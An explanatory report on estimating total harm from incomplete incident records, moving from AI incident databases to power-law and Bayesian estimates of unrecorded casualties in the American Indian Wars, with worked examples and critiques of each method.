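# Estimating the Total Harm from AI Incidents When Many Go Unreported

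## What a total of harm is, and what a record leaves out

The total harm from AI incidents is the sum of how badly people were harmed in every event where an AI system injured them, cost them money or damaged them in some other way. Nobody can calculate this directly because nobody has a full list of the events. Instead, there are AI incident databases, which are public collections of such events that editors and software assemble mostly from news reports. People want totals from these databases to tell which harms are large and which are growing. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 professionals who work on AI risk and found this demand across government, industry and academia.

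Researchers on war have worked on the same problem for longer. Their lists of battles are also incomplete, with small clashes missing most often, and some have tried to use patterns in the recorded battles to estimate what is missing. Their corrections assume that a big enough battle nearly always leaves a trace. A big AI harm can leave hardly any, so the corrections may not work for AI incidents.

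A made-up example shows why adding up the harm in a list gives too low a total. Suppose a record lists ten events that killed one person each, four that killed five each, and one that killed a hundred. The recorded deaths come to 10 + 20 + 100 = 130. If journalists noticed only one in ten of the one-death events, half of the five-death events, and all of the hundred-death events, the fifteen recorded events stand for about 100 + 8 + 1 = 109 real ones, and the real toll is about 100 + 40 + 100 = 240. The record contains 14% of the events but 54% of the deaths. Both percentages measure completeness, so a completeness figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to events or to harm.

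Even 240 may be too low. The journalists may have covered explosions and never looked at slow poisonings, or the worst accident the same machinery can produce may not have happened yet.

Real records can fall short by about as much as the invented one. *Using Power Laws to Estimate Conflict Size* (Friedman, 2014) gathered reports of 2,537 engagements in the American Indian Wars, with 25,643 recorded Native American casualties. Friedman estimated the true number at about 53,000 by extending a fitted curve to the skirmishes that nobody wrote down.

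### Number of events, mean severity and the chance of entering the record

Severity is the size of one event's harm in a stated unit, such as people killed, people affected or money lost. Once the unit is fixed, the total is a product:

total harm = number of events × mean severity

In the example, this is 109 × 2.2 = 240. The recorded events have a mean severity of 8.7, four times the true mean, because big events are more likely to be recorded. The number of recorded events is one seventh of the true number. These two errors partly cancel, so correcting only one of them can make the estimate worse. Multiplying the true number of events by the recorded mean gives 109 × 8.7, or about 945 deaths, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected sum.

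The reporting probability is the chance that an event that happened appears in the record. In war records it depends heavily on size. Gillespie (2017), in *Estimating the number of casualties in the American Indian war*, puts it in the statistician's phrase that battles "are not missing at random": a skirmish with one casualty drops out easily, while a fight that cost the US side over a hundred almost certainly does not. Write w(x) for the reporting probability of an event of severity x, f(x) for the true share of events that have that severity, and g(x) for their share among recorded events. Then

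g(x) = w(x) × f(x) / W

where W is the average reporting probability over all events. Dividing by W makes the recorded shares add up to one, and W is also the completeness of events, 15/109 in the example. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, traces the idea to a 1934 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher and gives the equation in this general form.

If w(x) were known, we could correct the record by counting each event in it 1/w(x) times. A one-death event would count ten times, a five-death event twice, and the largest once. Efromovich (2004), in *Density estimation for biased data*, credits this kind of reweighting to Cox (1969).

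The record shows only the product of w and f. Ten recorded one-death events could come from a hundred such events with a 10% chance of recording, or from ten with perfect recording, and the record alone can't distinguish the two. Any correction therefore needs either a second source that reveals w or an assumption about the shape of f. The estimates for the American Indian Wars rely on an assumption about f. Gillespie (2014), in *A complete data frame work for fitting power law distributions*, writes the recorded distribution as a heavy-tailed curve multiplied by a "difference function" that approaches 1 as events get larger. For a casualty record, this means assuming that the biggest events are all recorded.

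Whether an event gets recorded depends on more than its size. Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel for AI incidents. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by a database and judged within its scope. Losses compound across the stages, so if each one let through 70% of the events that reached it, about 12% of all events would end up in the database.

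Visibility here means every feature of a harm, other than its size, that affects whether people notice it, trace it to AI and report it. (Wildlife surveyors use "visibility bias" for an effect of size, the greater chance of spotting larger animals or groups, as *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) explains.) Two examples from Mengesha and colleagues show how much visibility can vary. A fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle brings in a regulator and is very likely to reach a database. A credit-scoring model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes, in a country where the news is not in English, may run for years and then be replaced without anyone having identified the pattern.

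The equation above still holds when reporting also depends on a second feature. Rao shows that w(x) is then an average over the mix of that feature found at severity x. But this average need not rise with severity, or approach 1 for the most severe events.

### Heavy tails and the exponent

Some quantities, such as human height, cluster around a typical value. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. For American towns, the ratio of largest to smallest population is at least 150,000. Town sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. The death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks are also heavy-tailed.

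The most common heavy-tailed distribution in this work is the power law, in which the frequency of events of size x is proportional to x to the power minus alpha. The higher the exponent, alpha, the faster frequency falls with size, and the rarer large events are. Real data seldom follow a power law down to the smallest events, so the cut-off, x_min, marks the size at or above which the recorded events do follow it. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, report that the exponent is usually between 2 and 3.

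A published exponent of 1.5 may mean an alpha of 2.5, because many authors plot the share of events that are at least as large as x, and that cumulative curve has an exponent of alpha minus 1. All exponents here are alphas. A power law can also look almost the same as a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve, over the range where data exist. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, fitted a power law to attacks that killed ten or more people, out of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and got an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1. Their test could not distinguish that fit from a lognormal one.

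The exponent decides whether missing small events matter to the total. For a continuous power law with alpha above 2, Newman derives the share of the total that comes from events larger than a given size. One minus that share belongs to the events below it:

share of harm from events below size s = 1 − (s / x_min)^(2 − alpha)

Here x_min is the size of the smallest event, and the power law holds from there upwards. If s is ten times x_min, events smaller than s account for 1 − 10^(−0.2), or 37%, of the harm when the exponent is 2.2, and 68% when it is 2.5. For an exponent below 2, the formula fails and event sizes need a cap. With an exponent of 1.5, an x_min of 1 and a cap of one million, events smaller than 10 account for about 0.2% of the harm.

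| Exponent | Share of events below 10 × x_min | Share of harm from those events | True total divided by recorded total, if the record lacks all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (capped at 1,000,000 × x_min) | 68% | 0.2% | 1.002 |
| 2.2 | 94% | 37% | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 97% | 68% | 3.2 |
| 3.0 | 99% | 90% | 10 |

So a record can measure total harm almost perfectly even if it lacks two thirds of all events, but one that lacks 97% of them can be wrong by a factor of three. Small errors in the exponent also matter a good deal. For terrorist attacks with at least ten deaths, the exponent is 2.4, plus or minus 0.1, so attacks with fewer than a hundred deaths could account for 50% to 68% of the deaths in this group.

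The calculation also depends on the smallest event it includes. If the number of large events and the exponent of 2.5 stay fixed, extending the curve to events a tenth the size of the old minimum multiplies the total by 3.2 again. Deaths have a natural minimum, since a fatal event kills at least one person, but financial loss and distress have no useful minimum. With an exponent above 2, a total for fraud losses or emotional harm therefore depends partly on the smallest harm someone decides to count.

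### Why the mean can be infinite

If severity has no upper limit, total harm is finite only when the exponent is above 2. Sorting events into severity bands of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on shows why. Events in each band are ten times worse than those in the band below. With an exponent of 2.5, they are also about 32 times rarer, so each band adds about a third as much harm as the one below, and the total approaches a finite limit. With an exponent of exactly 2, they are only ten times rarer, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Below 2, each band adds more harm than the one below.

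Any actual list of events has a finite average, even if the process that produced it has an infinite mean. Newman explains that in this case the list's average is no longer a guide to anything. A second list from the same process may have an average many times larger because it includes one enormous event.

Actual harms have a ceiling. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, note that no war can kill more people than are alive, 7.2 billion when they wrote, so the true mean for wars must be finite. A finite mean can still be hard to estimate. In the example with an exponent of 1.5 and a cap of one million, half of all events have a severity below about 4, while the mean is 1,000. Raising the cap to ten million increases the mean to about 3,160, but a list of a hundred events would have only about a 7% chance of containing any above the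 old cap.

The largest wars seem to account for most of the harm from war. Newman gives an exponent of 1.8 for 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, measuring severity as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring countries. Cirillo and Taleb, who studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, report that their results would hold even if a third of the data were lost. We would expect this if the missing conflicts are mostly small and the large ones cause nearly all the deaths.

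### Three gaps

A recorded total can fall short in three ways that call for different remedies.

The most familiar gap is small events missing from a record that covers others of the same kind. For example, a list of battles might include only some skirmishes. Here w(x) is low but above zero, so some small events are recorded, and we can estimate the rest by extrapolating a curve from the large events. Whether the gap matters depends on the exponent, as the table shows.

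Whole kinds of harm can also be missing from the record, which means w is zero or close to it for all harm of that kind, however large. Reweighting cannot correct for this because there are no records to reweight. Efromovich's theorems assume that w stays above some positive number. In Rao's example from genetics, a survey of families affected by albinism can never find two parents who both carry the gene but whose children all happen not to have the condition. The laws of inheritance predict how many such families there should be, but no comparable law predicts how many AI incidents are missing from the record.

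The harms missing from AI incident records are probably slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related incidents from three public repositories, lists dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional disturbance among the harms that rarely produce a discrete event for anyone to report. The study infers this from how the repositories gather their material and does not measure how much is missing. It also reports that every incident reached the record through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant or regulator, and none through a child's own account. War records also have gaps. Cirillo and Taleb have no data on conflicts among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived. They argue that most of the conflicts missing from their data were probably not among the very largest. That is plausible for wars, but there is no obvious equivalent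 argument for harms that are widespread and quiet.

A record also leaves out very large events that have not happened yet. Even a perfect record of the past would lack them, so they do not belong in a total of harm already done, but an estimate of expected annual harm should include them, and people often use a past average as that estimate. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack. Clauset and Woodard removed that event from the data, fitted curves to the rest, and estimated an 11% to 35% chance that at least one attack of that size would occur between 1968 and 2007. An average of attacks before 2001 therefore left out a possibility that was not remote. Friedman notes that his own method applies the same logic in reverse, using large recorded events to estimate small unrecorded ones.

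No war in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19% of the world's population, but larger wars are possible, and allowing for them raises the mean to at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. In a later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb, again with Cirillo, puts the ratio at three or more. Both figures are minimums, so they are consistent, but the minimum doubled within five years, which suggests that the recorded wars give only a rough idea of the size of wars that nobody has seen.

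## American Indian Wars: extending a fitted curve down to the small events

The United States fought Native American tribes from 1776 until 1890, mostly in small clashes, and historians have no reliable count of the casualties. To estimate the unrecorded casualties, Friedman fitted a power law to the larger engagements and extended it down to engagements with a single casualty.

### The recorded engagements

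Friedman merged six published lists of engagements. The longest, which George Webb drew from army records and published in 1939, has 1,177 engagements. The six lists contain 3,920 reports of 2,537 separate engagements, because many fights appear in more than one list. They record 25,643 Native American casualties, from 86 tribes, and 10,476 US casualties.

Casualties here are people, whether or not they were fighting, who were killed, mortally wounded or captured, so the totals below are not death tolls. The totals also leave out losses from displacement and disease, and disease alone killed far more Native Americans than the fighting did.

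Some of the casualty counts are approximate. Where lists gave different figures for the same fight, Friedman averaged them, and where a source gave only "several" or "a few", he entered five. Casualties estimated from such wording make up less than 2% of the recorded total on each side.

Friedman fitted a separate curve to each side's casualties. Each curve includes only engagements in which that side had at least one recorded casualty. Of the 2,537 engagements, only 1,297 have recorded Native American casualties and only 1,233 have recorded US ones. In the rest, either the side in question had no casualties or nobody recorded them.

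### Fitting the curve

He used the procedure of Clauset and colleagues, which estimates both the exponent and the cut-off from the data. Suppose for now that we know the cut-off. The exponent then comes from maximum likelihood: for each possible alpha, work out how probable the recorded sizes would be if a power law with that alpha had produced them, and keep the alpha that makes them most probable. For whole-number sizes and a cut-off of about six or more, the answer is very close to

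alpha = 1 + n / (sum of ln(x / (x_min − 0.5)))

where n is the number of events at or above the cut-off and the sum runs over those events. Take a cut-off of 20 and four engagements with 20, 25, 40 and 120 casualties. The four logarithms add up to 2.81, so alpha is 1 + 4/2.81, or 2.42. If the largest engagement had 1,200 casualties instead, alpha would fall to 1.78.

Many researchers have instead drawn a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line to it. Clauset and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 artificial values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Maximum likelihood gave 2.49 or 2.50, while lines fitted to histograms gave between 1.2 and 1.5.

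Maximum likelihood can't choose the cut-off, since each cut-off leaves a different set of events to explain. The procedure for that is a search:

1. Pick a candidate cut-off and set aside every smaller event.
2. Fit alpha to the events that remain.
3. At each size, compare the share of the remaining events that are at least that large with the share on the fitted curve, and note the largest gap between the two.
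4. Do the same for every other candidate, and keep the cut-off whose largest gap is smallest.

If the cut-off is too low, the fit includes sizes at which many events are missing, so the curve fits badly. If it is too high, few events remain, so chance irregularities widen the gap between the curve and the data.

Clauset and colleagues also recommend testing whether a power law is plausible. The analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted curve, refits each one, and counts how often the largest gap between the artificial data and their fitted curve exceeds the gap in the real data. If that happens 10% of the time or less, they reject the power law. Passing means little for a small data set, because with about 100 events the test could not reliably reject a power law even for data from a quite different distribution. Friedman does not report this test for the Indian Wars, although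 he compares the power law with a lognormal.

The search gave him a cut-off of 20 and an exponent of 2.21 for Native American casualties, and a cut-off of 4 and an exponent of 2.00 for US casualties. His projections imply that only about 275 engagements reached the Native American cut-off. These determine the shape of the whole curve, and the other thousand or so engagements with Native American casualties affect it only through the choice of cut-off. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 events for a reliable exponent, but in a deliberately difficult test they needed about 1,000 events above the cut-off to locate it well. By those standards, 275 engagements are enough to estimate the exponent but may be too few to locate the cut-off.

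Statisticians have also criticised the search itself. In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) tested it on data that follow a power law all the way down, where the right choice is to keep everything. In large samples it discarded more than half the data about 8% of the time, and the typical error in the exponent was 37% larger than necessary. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) calls the method ad hoc and reports that the accompanying test rejected a power law for artificial data whose tails did follow one.

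A cut-off that is somewhat too high mostly adds noise to the estimated exponent. That noise would be tolerable if Friedman wanted only to describe large battles, but he extends the curve over a twentyfold range of sizes, which magnifies the effect of a small error in the exponent.

### From 166 skirmishes to 12,111

The exponent fixes the ratio between the numbers of engagements at any two sizes. With an exponent of 2.21, the curve has about 44 engagements with exactly one casualty for every engagement with 20 or more. Multiplying 44 by the 275 large engagements gives about 12,100 with one casualty, and Friedman's more exact figure is 12,111. Dividing 12,111 by 2 to the power 2.21, which is 4.63, gives 2,618 engagements with two casualties, and dividing it by 10 to the power 2.21 gives 75 with ten.

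| Native American casualties in the engagement | Recorded engagements | Engagements on the curve | Casualties to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 12,111 | 11,945 |
| 2 | 138 | 2,618 | 4,959 |
| 3 | 107 | 1,068 | 2,882 |
| 10 | 48 | 75 | 257 |
| 15 | 34 | 30 | −53 |
| 19 | 6 | 18 | 230 |
| All sizes | 1,297 | 17,976 | 27,718 |

The negative number at 15 probably comes from rounding. Someone who thought a fight had killed 14 or 16 people may have written 15, so the record has more fights with 15 deaths than the curve predicts, and Friedman subtracts the surplus.

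Adding 27,718 casualties to the 25,643 recorded gives his total of 53,361. The article also gives a smaller addition of 19,786, which covers only engagements with one, two or three casualties. If the total is right, the record contains 7% of the engagements with Native American casualties and 48% of the casualties.

The correction is much smaller on the US side. The curve predicts 1,490 engagements with one US casualty, compared with 430 in the record. Friedman adds 1,413 casualties, for a total of 11,889. By this estimate, the record contains about half of the engagements and 88% of the casualties. (The article's table gives 2,075 as the projected number of engagements, but its rows imply 2,453.) Because the cut-off is 4, the curve is only needed to estimate the number of engagements with one, two or three casualties, which leaves less room for error.

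Friedman uses the fitted curve only below the cut-off and uses the recorded casualties above it. This avoids the infinite mean that an exponent of 2.00 would give if he used the curve for large battles too.

### How far the total can move

To measure the uncertainty, Friedman used a bootstrap. He drew 1,297 engagements at random from the 1,297 in the record, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appeared several times and others not at all. He then refitted the cut-off and exponent and calculated a new total. Over 10,000 repetitions, the Native American total averaged 50,994, with a standard deviation of 13,330. The US total averaged 11,849, with a standard deviation of 1,485.

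The exponent varied by only about 0.10 in these repetitions. If the cut-off and the 275 large engagements are held fixed, an exponent of 2.11 gives a total of about 45,000 Native American casualties, and an exponent of 2.31 gives about 64,000. The errors are also skewed toward high totals. Of the 10,000 repetitions, 86 gave totals above 100,000, and the highest was 236,475.

In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a cut-off and complained that analysts often ignore the uncertainty in that choice. Friedman's bootstrap includes this uncertainty because he searches for the cut-off again in each repetition. But he assumes in every repetition that the record has all the large engagements and that the small ones follow the same curve, so the standard deviation does not measure how wrong the total would be if either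 assumption failed.

Friedman also grouped the engagements, fitted a curve to each group, and added up the results. Grouping by region gave 55,507 Native American casualties, and grouping by tribe population gave 62,122. Grouping by period gave 55,689, only 4% above the original estimate, but the figures for the separate periods are odd.

| Period | Exponent | Recorded engagements | Recorded casualties | Estimated casualties | Share of casualties recorded |
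|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1814 | 1.68 | 68 | 4,163 | 4,605 | 90% |
| 1815–1864 | 2.16 | 531 | 12,547 | 23,729 | 53% |
| 1865–1890 | 2.38 | 698 | 8,933 | 27,355 | 33% |

These fits imply that the record is most complete for the earliest period and least complete for the latest. That is hard to believe, because two of the six lists do not reach back before 1815 and Webb's begins only in 1790. More likely, the lists include mainly the big early battles and miss medium-sized fights as well as small ones. The recorded sizes would then skew large, making the fitted exponent too low and the correction too small. Alternatively, early fights may really have been larger, since alliances of several tribes fought the United States in those years. The fit cannot distinguish between the two explanations, so the close agreement between the totals is weak support for either of them.

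Replacing the power law with a lognormal distribution changes the total more. The two curves fit engagements with at least 20 Native American casualties almost equally well, and a statistical comparison gives no reason to prefer either (p = 0.93). Below 20 casualties, the lognormal has fewer engagements than the power law, because it bends downwards towards the small sizes on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line. The lognormal total is 36,892.

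Friedman describes this as a 31% reduction, which is correct for the total, but the total includes 25,643 recorded casualties that are the same under either curve. The number he adds to them falls by 59%, from 27,718 to 11,249. More than half of the correction therefore depends on a choice between two curves that we can't tell apart from the data.

Data often cannot show whether a power law or a lognormal is the right curve. Clauset and colleagues compared the two in 24 data sets, including wars and terrorist attacks, and could rule out the lognormal in only one. They warn that two curves that match over the range of the data can differ enormously outside it. They were writing about forecasts of very large events, but the warning applies equally to small ones.

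Friedman prefers the power law because it is simple and because researchers have found it in many conflicts. Some newer evidence supports his choice. In *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) used a third of their 273 conflicts to predict the mix of event sizes in the rest. Power laws gave tighter predictions than lognormals, with little or no loss of accuracy. But that comparison covered only events with at least ten deaths, and Friedman's two totals differ because of much smaller events.

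### Does the record have all the large engagements?

Friedman considers this assumption fairly safe. Battles such as the Sioux defeat of George Custer in 1876 were famous at the time, and any large battle stood out because the army was small and saw little fighting. The data also fit his account. The army had better information about its own losses than about Native American losses, and the US data follow a power law down to four casualties, while the Native American data follow one only down to 20.

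If the assumption is wrong, the recorded curve may not show it. If the lists missed half of all engagements with 20 or more casualties, regardless of size, the curve above 20 would have the same shape and exponent, but the true total would be about 107,000. The curve could also look normal if larger engagements were more likely to be recorded. For example, if the reporting probability rose in proportion to size to the power 0.3, reaching 100% at 1,000 casualties, a true exponent of 2.5 would look like 2.2, and the recorded sizes below 1,000 would still follow a power law. An engagement with 20 casualties would then have only a 31% chance of being in the record. Gillespie modelled the reporting probability directly and estimates that it passes 95% only at 57 Native American casualties, well above Friedman's cut-off.

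The engagements most likely to be missing are massacres of Native Americans by people outside the army. The historian Benjamin Madley counted 370 massacres in California between 1846 and 1873, according to USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*. He estimates that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 California Indians in those years, including those who died in hundreds of individual killings. That is 37% to 63% of the Native American casualties in Friedman's record, which covers the whole country for more than a century.

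The two counts only partly overlap. Friedman collected military engagements that involved regular or militia forces, so his definition may exclude killings by vigilantes. If it does, his total could be right for those engagements and still be much too low as a measure of frontier violence. If some of the larger massacres fit his definition but are missing from his data, his estimate is too low even by that definition.

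A more recent compilation also suggests that Friedman underestimated, unless it includes many killings that he would not have counted as engagements. *native american database* describes a list of more than 60,000 deaths of Native Americans and settlers in the American West during the nineteenth century. Friedman's estimates for the two sides total only 65,250, although they also include captures, the eastern states and the years from 1776.

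Other lists are less useful for checking Friedman's data. Bales and Annerfalk (2024) coded 1,375 conflicts from the early 1500s to 1901, but they started from the work of Michael Nunnally, whose book is one of Friedman's six sources. A researcher could check the data directly by taking massacres with at least 20 deaths from an independent history and looking for them in Friedman's list. His casualty figures and their dates are public, and *The poweRlaw package* (Gillespie, 2024) gives code for refitting the curve, so anyone who found missing massacres could see how much they change the total.

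### Do small engagements follow the same curve?

Friedman calls this assumption the more contentious one. He notes that small earthquakes are much rarer than a power law implies. Instruments may miss some of them, but there may also be a minimum energy below which no earthquake happens. He sees no obvious reason for a similar minimum in war.

When one person dies in a clash on the frontier, it is often unclear whether the death was part of a war or an ordinary murder. Friedman dealt with this by including whatever his sources included, but he can't use the curve to classify the 11,945 one-casualty engagements that he adds. These make up 22% of his Native American total, and under a stricter definition of war, many of them might not belong in it even if they happened.

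Data from modern conflicts do not settle whether the curve holds for small events. Spagat and colleagues found that their power-law predictions did worst for very small and very large events, and they note that the fitted curves are not meant to apply below the cut-off. Small events may really depart from the curve, or they may be missing from the data. Friedman faces the same ambiguity. Borrowing an exponent from other wars would not avoid it, since Spagat and colleagues' estimates mostly lie between 1.6 and 4.0. Using their median of 2.5 in place of 2.21 would raise Friedman's Native American total to about 96,000.

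Friedman therefore looked for nearly complete records of small events, and chose those of US combat deaths in Iraq, Vietnam and Korea. The US government recorded the date, place, unit and cause of each death. He reconstructed incidents from the lists of names by grouping soldiers who died from the same cause in the same place on the same day, with some further checks for Iraq. After he removed deaths from accidents, illness and other non-combat causes, the lists had about 3,400 names for Iraq, 47,537 for Vietnam and 33,747 for Korea.

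In all three wars, the search put the cut-off at one death. No deadly incident is smaller than that, so the method adds no deaths and the estimated total correctly equals the number of names. If incidents with one or two deaths had been much rarer than the curve implies, the cut-off would have been higher and Friedman would have added deaths that never happened. The test is therefore evidence that small incidents can follow the same curve as large ones, at least for the deaths of soldiers in a modern army.

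The test does not show that the method gives the right number when events are missing. With a cut-off of one there is nothing to extrapolate, so the test doesn't check the step that produces half of the Native American total. A procedure that always reported zero missing deaths would have passed too. We also can't tell from the test whether Native American losses followed the same pattern, because the figures for those losses include captives and noncombatants and come largely from the opposing army's reports.

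Friedman could have used the Vietnam list for a harder test, but the article doesn't report one. He could have deleted most of the incidents with one death, half of those with five and none of the largest, then checked whether the method recovered the right number.

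## The same wars again: a Bayesian model of which battles were recorded

Gillespie built a model to re-estimate the casualties of the same wars and ran that kind of test on it, though with artificial battles. He dropped Friedman's cut-off. In his model, the chance that a battle was recorded rises smoothly with its size, and he fitted the model to every recorded battle, down to those with a single casualty.

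### From a battle to a number in a list

In the model, the true sizes of battles follow a power law down to one casualty. The share of battles with x casualties is x^(−alpha) / zeta(alpha). Dividing by zeta(alpha), which is the sum of 1, 2^(−alpha), 3^(−alpha) and so on, makes the shares add up to one. With an exponent alpha of 2.2, 67% of battles have one casualty, 15% have two and 0.4% have ten. Each side's casualties have their own exponent.

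A battle with x casualties then enters the record with probability

w(x) = 1 − exp(−lambda − mu × (x − 1))

Lambda sets the chance that a battle with one casualty is recorded, and mu sets how fast that chance rises as casualties increase. Each further casualty multiplies the chance that the battle goes unrecorded by exp(−mu). If mu is 0.05, this factor is about 0.95, as if each extra casualty gave the battle another 5% chance of being recorded. Price and Ball (2014) call this dependence on size "event size bias".

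Gillespie set lambda to 0.007 and mu to 0.05 so that his artificial battles would resemble the Native American record. With these values, a battle with one casualty has a 1 − exp(−0.007), or 0.7%, chance of being recorded. With 20 casualties, the exponent is −0.007 − 0.05 × 19 = −0.957 and the chance is 62%. With 100 casualties, it is 99.3%. Friedman assumed that the record included every engagement with 20 or more Native American casualties, but by this formula it would lack 38% of those with exactly 20.

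The recorded number of casualties may also be wrong. Gillespie gives the counts a Poisson error, in which the variance equals the true number, so the count for a battle with 100 casualties is typically off by about 10. He excludes counts of zero, because a battle with no recorded casualties would already be missing. Under this model, a recorded fight that really had one casualty has only a 58% chance of being listed with one, and is otherwise listed with two or more. That is a large error for such a small fight, especially on the US side, where the army knew its own losses.

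Apart from this effect, errors are as likely to make the recorded numbers too high as too low. For more recent wars, the people who compile the data think the recorded numbers are usually too low. In *The underreported death toll of wars*, Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024) questioned the coders of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a database of organised violence since 1989. The coders put under-reporting at around 100% for events with one recorded death and around 30% for events with a hundred. These figures are beliefs, not measurements, and they cover only events in the database. On the frontier, the numbers could also have been too high, because officers were counting enemy losses. Friedman quotes the historian Gregory Michno, who thought the army's figures reasonably accurate because fellow soldiers would have corrected an officer who inflated them.

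Some counts are rounded to a multiple of five. The Native American record has 69 battles with four casualties, 126 with five and 51 with six. In the model, counts of one and two stay as they are, and any larger count has a probability p of moving to the nearest multiple of five. Gillespie didn't model coarser rounding, although the two largest Native American figures are exactly 1,000 and 2,000. Those two battles account for 12% of recorded Native American casualties, but an error of several hundred in each would change his final total by only one or two per cent.

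### The priors

A Bayesian analysis begins with prior distributions, which describe how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before looking at the data. Combining the priors with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. Gillespie wanted his priors to reflect the beliefs that the record includes at least one in a thousand and at most 95% of one-casualty battles, that it is more complete for US losses than for Native American ones, and that it is unlikely to be missing large battles.

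| Unknown | Prior | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, for each side | Every value from 1.5 to 3 equally plausible | Above 3, large battles would hardly ever happen; below about 1.9, the curve produces impossibly large ones |
| Lambda, US losses | Lognormal, median 1 | Chance of recording a one-casualty battle is probably between 13% and 99.9%, with a median of 63% |
| Lambda, Native American losses | Lognormal, median 0.05 | The same chance is probably between 0.3% and 55%, with a median of 5% |
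| Mu, for each side | Same as for lambda | At the Native American medians, a battle with 100 casualties has a 99.3% chance of being in the record |
| Probability of rounding, for each side | Every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible | No prior view |

"Probably" here means with 95% probability under the prior. The priors fit the stated beliefs only loosely. For US losses, they give a 14% chance that the record includes more than 95% of the battles with one casualty.

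Gillespie also linked the two sides, so that if the recording of US losses turns out to be good, the prior for Native American losses shifts towards better recording too. Gillespie writes at one point that this link runs through the exponents, but the priors set out in the article link one side's lambda to the other's, and likewise for mu, and leave the exponents independent.

### Fitting the curve without the missing battles

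Nobody knows how many battles are missing, so a model that had to assign a size to each of them would be very awkward to fit. Gillespie avoided this by working with the sizes of the recorded battles alone. Among those, the share with x true casualties is proportional to

(1 − exp(−lambda − mu × (x − 1))) × x^(−alpha)

which is the product of reporting probability and true share from the start of this report, with a particular formula for each. The missing battles have dropped out. He dealt with rounding in a similar way. A recorded 10 could be a true count of ten or a rounded count of 8, 9, 11 or 12, so he added up the probabilities of all these possibilities.

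He estimated the posterior distribution using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through possible values of the unknowns that visits more plausible values more often. He ran it for 2.1 million steps, which took about nine hours, then dropped the first 100,000 and kept every hundredth of the rest. That left 20,000 sets of values for alpha, lambda, mu and p.

The last step is to estimate the casualties in the missing battles. Each set of values implies an average reporting probability, which gives an estimate of how many battles are missing. For the values used in the simulation, this probability is 5.9%, so there are about 17 real battles for every recorded one. The sizes of the missing battles follow the power law multiplied by the probability of going unrecorded. Adding their casualties to the recorded ones gives a total for each set of values, and the totals from all the sets form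 a posterior distribution.

So the model also allows for hardly any large missing battles. With the simulation's values, 20,000 battles would include about 88 with 57 or more casualties, and only one or two of those would be missing from the record. If Friedman's sources left out several large massacres, Gillespie's correction would miss them too.

### The test on artificial battles

To test the model, Gillespie generated 20,000 battles from a power law with an exponent of 2.2, with about 64,000 casualties in all. He removed battles at random according to the reporting formula, added counting errors, and rounded counts with a probability of 19%. About 31,000 casualties remained in the artificial record. He then fitted the model to that record alone. The true values of alpha, lambda, mu and p and the true total all fell within their 95% ranges.

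This is a harder test than Friedman's, because more than half of the casualties were missing and the method had to recover them. But Gillespie generated the artificial battles with the same formulas he then fitted. The test is good evidence that the algorithm works when battle sizes follow a power law and recording depends on size in the assumed way, but it can't show whether either assumption held on the frontier. The article also reports only one artificial data set, so we don't know how often the 95% range would contain the true total in repeated tests.

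In the artificial data, chance also affects the recorded casualties more than the missing ones. A power law with these values gives 20,000 battles an average total of about 75,000 casualties, compared with 64,000 in Gillespie's sample. Nearly all of the difference is in the recorded part, which has the large battles. His artificial record was missing about 33,000 casualties, close to the average of 34,000 that the formulas give. So if the assumptions hold and the parameters are known, the missing harm is fairly predictable, even though the total is not.

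### 20,551 battles

| | Native American losses | US losses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded battles | 1,297 | 1,232 |
| Estimated battles | 20,551 | 2,287 |
| Share of battles in the record | 6% | 54% |
| Recorded casualties | 25,643 | 10,476 |
| Estimated casualties | about 60,000 | about 11,500 |
| Share of casualties in the record | 43% | 91% |
| Chance of recording a one-casualty battle | 1% | 46% |
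| Size at which that chance passes 95% | 57 | 10 |

The estimates are averages over the posterior distribution. The record is far better for US losses, and those figures are rounded about half as often.

Gillespie's Native American total is larger than Friedman's, at about 60,000 compared with 53,000. The US total is slightly smaller, at about 11,500 compared with 11,900, although Gillespie describes both totals as larger. Gillespie estimates that Friedman's sources include 46% of the battles with one US casualty, while Friedman's curve implies 29%, so Gillespie adds fewer missing battles.

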